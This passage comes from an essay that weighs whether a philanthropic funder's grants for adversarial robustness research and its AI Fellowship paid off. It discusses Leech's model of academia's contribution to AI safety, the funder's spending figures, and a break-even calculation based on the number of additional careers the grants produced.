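But funders can also narrow academic research. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe have joked about why academics take up mechanistic interpretability, a popular branch of interpretability research: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for it misguided and partly blamed grantmakers.

Open Philanthropy gave its AI fellows a broad mandate, which could ease this pressure. A student whose supervisor had no interest in AI risk may also have valued the other fellows more than the stipend.

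Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) argues more generally for early bets, which the organization made when it was short of talented people to fund. The letter's main example is the programme that became MATS, a student side project when it received $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100.

MATS shows that a small early grant can achieve a lot. The robustness grants look worse by comparison, since the median one was larger, at $330,000. But Coefficient Giving picked this example after seeing the results, and in 2019 the student project may well have looked like the worse bet.

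The argument from expertise is more specific to robustness. Chatbots created a need for people who knew how to break models, and laboratories that had practiced on image models began breaking chatbots within months. A funder could see supporting those laboratories as a kind of insurance.

Rando and colleagues give reasons to think robustness research has helped less with chatbots than one might hope. Image researchers could define an attack precisely, as a change smaller than ε that causes a wrong label. Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition. People still find better jailbreaks than automated methods do. Defences with mathematical guarantees, such as Kolter's randomized smoothing, depend on a limit to what the attacker can change, so they do not carry over to chatbots, where there is no such limit.

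The habit of testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works did carry over to AI safety research. But Carlini, whose attacks on recent jailbreak defences show the value of such testing, had the habit without receiving a grant.

### Leech's model of what academics contribute

How much do academics help with alignment when they are not trying to? Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, offered an estimate. Leech, then a doctoral student, thought that effective altruists underestimated the amount of useful research because they counted only people who explicitly worked on AI safety. His starting point was the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who, by his rough estimate, worked on AI. The share of their work that matters for safety is

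SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work devoted to capabilities, and S is the share devoted to short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety, which for Leech meant controlling AGI. He gave robustness as a classic case of overlap between capabilities and safety, because an unreliable system is both less useful and less safe.

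Some invented values show how the model works. If C is 90%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%, then

SR = (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.95%

With 90,000 academics, that is the equivalent of 855 people. Leech assumed that such work is 80% less effective than work aimed explicitly at AGI, so they would count as 171 dedicated researchers. For comparison, he cited a review of the field that included about 110 researchers who had published in 2019.

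Leech was confident only that the academic contribution was notable. His estimates varied so widely that he told readers not to trust the averages. But he left out industry and the best-known university centers for AI safety, which made his estimates more conservative.

Critics wanted a larger discount. A commenter whom others call Buck gave Leech roughly a 30% chance of being about right, but thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated safety community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example, 110 dedicated researchers would then account for 70% of the value and 855 academics for 30%:

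discount = 1 − (110 × 0.3 / 0.7) / 855 ≈ 94%

Buck also pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, including adversarial training, and had then named two from the safety community in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Another commenter objected that the same reasoning would imply animal welfare isn't neglected, since so many academics study animals. Leech replied that he would have preferred to weight contributions by value but had used headcounts because they were easier to get.

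Neither discount settles whether the robustness grants were worthwhile. If Leech is right, robustness research helps with alignment, but academics do a lot of it without philanthropic money, so a grant helps only if it adds to the total. Buck thought more of the same research was worth little, in which case a grant would have to change what the researcher is trying to do to be worthwhile. He was pessimistic about that too, because he had the impression that most university safety researchers had supervisors without very good ideas about long-term alignment.

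Leech also expected academics to do more safety research over time and perhaps overtake the dedicated community. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports that some parts of the field "are now mainstream" and that it has become hard to find everyone who works on them. If universities were going to take up the subject anyway, early grants could only have made them do so sooner.

### What the funder's budget shows

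Open Philanthropy's later spending doesn't clearly show how it judged its early grants, because two sets of figures show opposite trends. In 2024 an outsider sorted the technical safety grants in its public database, mostly by title, and found that the total without evaluations and benchmarks had fallen by 83% in two years. The funder's own figures, which include evaluations, rise over the same period.

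| Year | Outside count, without evaluations | Funder's figures, with evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | About $25 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | About $25 million by mid-October |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) | $46 million |
| 2025 | Not covered | $157 million |

The large gap for 2022 is probably due to different definitions. The outside count included every AI grant not about policy, even grants for training people, which a separate team at Open Philanthropy handled. For 2024, about half of the funder's total went to benchmarks for AI agents, so other technical research received perhaps $20–25 million. Spending on that research may have fallen since 2022, but probably by much less than 83%.

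Staffing explains some of the changes. Ajeya Cotra, who then led technical safety grantmaking, wrote in *New roles on my team* (2023) that the three people who had run the programme left in 2021, and that for a time nobody was in overall charge. After Cotra took up grantmaking in late 2022, she spent months on emergency grants for projects that had lost funding when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor, collapsed. Even so, she wrote that giving in 2022 and 2023 was considerably higher than in the several years before, when Open Philanthropy made most of its robustness grants.

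Her successor, Peter Favaloro, also blamed a shortage of grantmakers, but added that his team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. A critic could reasonably ask why there were so few after years of field-building.

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), the funder's chief executive, wrote that technical safety spending had been too slow, partly because of trouble hiring senior staff and partly because of "disappointment with the returns" to earlier spending. That disappointment is the most useful admission for critics, but he did not say which grants had disappointed, and the robustness grants were only a small part of the total. He regretted having spent too little, and thought the organization had been slow to notice that better AI models were making technical research more productive.

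Spending more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates that Coefficient Giving spent about $400 million on AI safety of all kinds in 2025 and will spend $1 billion in 2026. The basis for the $1 billion figure is unclear, and Coefficient Giving warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not grow dramatically that year.

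None of these changes shows whether the robustness grants worked. A funder may stop funding a subject because the grants failed, because others now pay for it, or because the staff who understood it have left. It may also resume funding for reasons unrelated to past results, as Open Philanthropy did in 2025, when jailbreaks had made adversarial research more urgent.

### Where the two sides disagree

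Supporters and critics disagree about how much robustness research helps with safety, how many lasting careers the money produced and what the researchers would have done without it. A simple condition shows how these questions fit together. The grants were worth their cost if

a · s · C + n · v ≥ C

*C* is the cost, *a* is the share of the research that would not have happened otherwise, and *s* is the value of a dollar of robustness research compared with a dollar spent directly on alignment. The number of additional people with lasting careers in safety is *n*, and *v* is what the funder would pay for one such career.

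The robustness grants cost about $6.6 million. Suppose v is $2 million, enough to employ a researcher for almost seven years at $300,000 a year. A supporter who set a at 70% and s at 50% would value the research alone at $2.3 million, and the grants would need to produce about two additional careers to break even. A sceptic who set a at 20% and s at 10% would value the research at only $0.1 million, but the grants would still need to produce only about three additional careers.

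With these numbers, whether robustness counts as safety work makes a difference of only one career. It matters much more whether the money produced two or three additional careers at all. Only people who would otherwise have done something else count, so that bar is higher than it may sound for 14 researchers and all their students. Kolter and Madry both took senior safety roles, but both had other routes into them. Studies of other fields also suggest that grants rarely move established scientists far, so the additional careers would more likely be among students, whom the grant records mostly don't name.

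The AI Fellowship cost about $9 million for 41 students, or $220,000 each. If the research itself had no value, the programme needed to produce four or five additional lasting careers in safety to justify its cost. That means raising the average fellow's chance of such a career by about 11 percentage points, an effect that would be easy to miss in a group of 41.

The answer also depends heavily on v. At $500,000 per career, the fellowship would have needed 18 additional careers, which is implausible given how many fellows already wanted to work on alignment. At $5 million, it would have needed two. Coefficient Giving notes that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies, so a high v is not absurd for a leading researcher. But a salary doesn't measure how much someone reduces the risk.

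A funder who fears rapid AI progress would also have to subtract any harm done by fellows who made AI more capable, such as Noam Brown, but only if they would not have done that work without the fellowship.

Even grants that pass this test might not have been the best use of the money. For $6.6 million, Open Philanthropy could have made 26 grants the size of the first one to MATS. But it would have had to find 26 such projects when, by its own account, people to fund were scarce.
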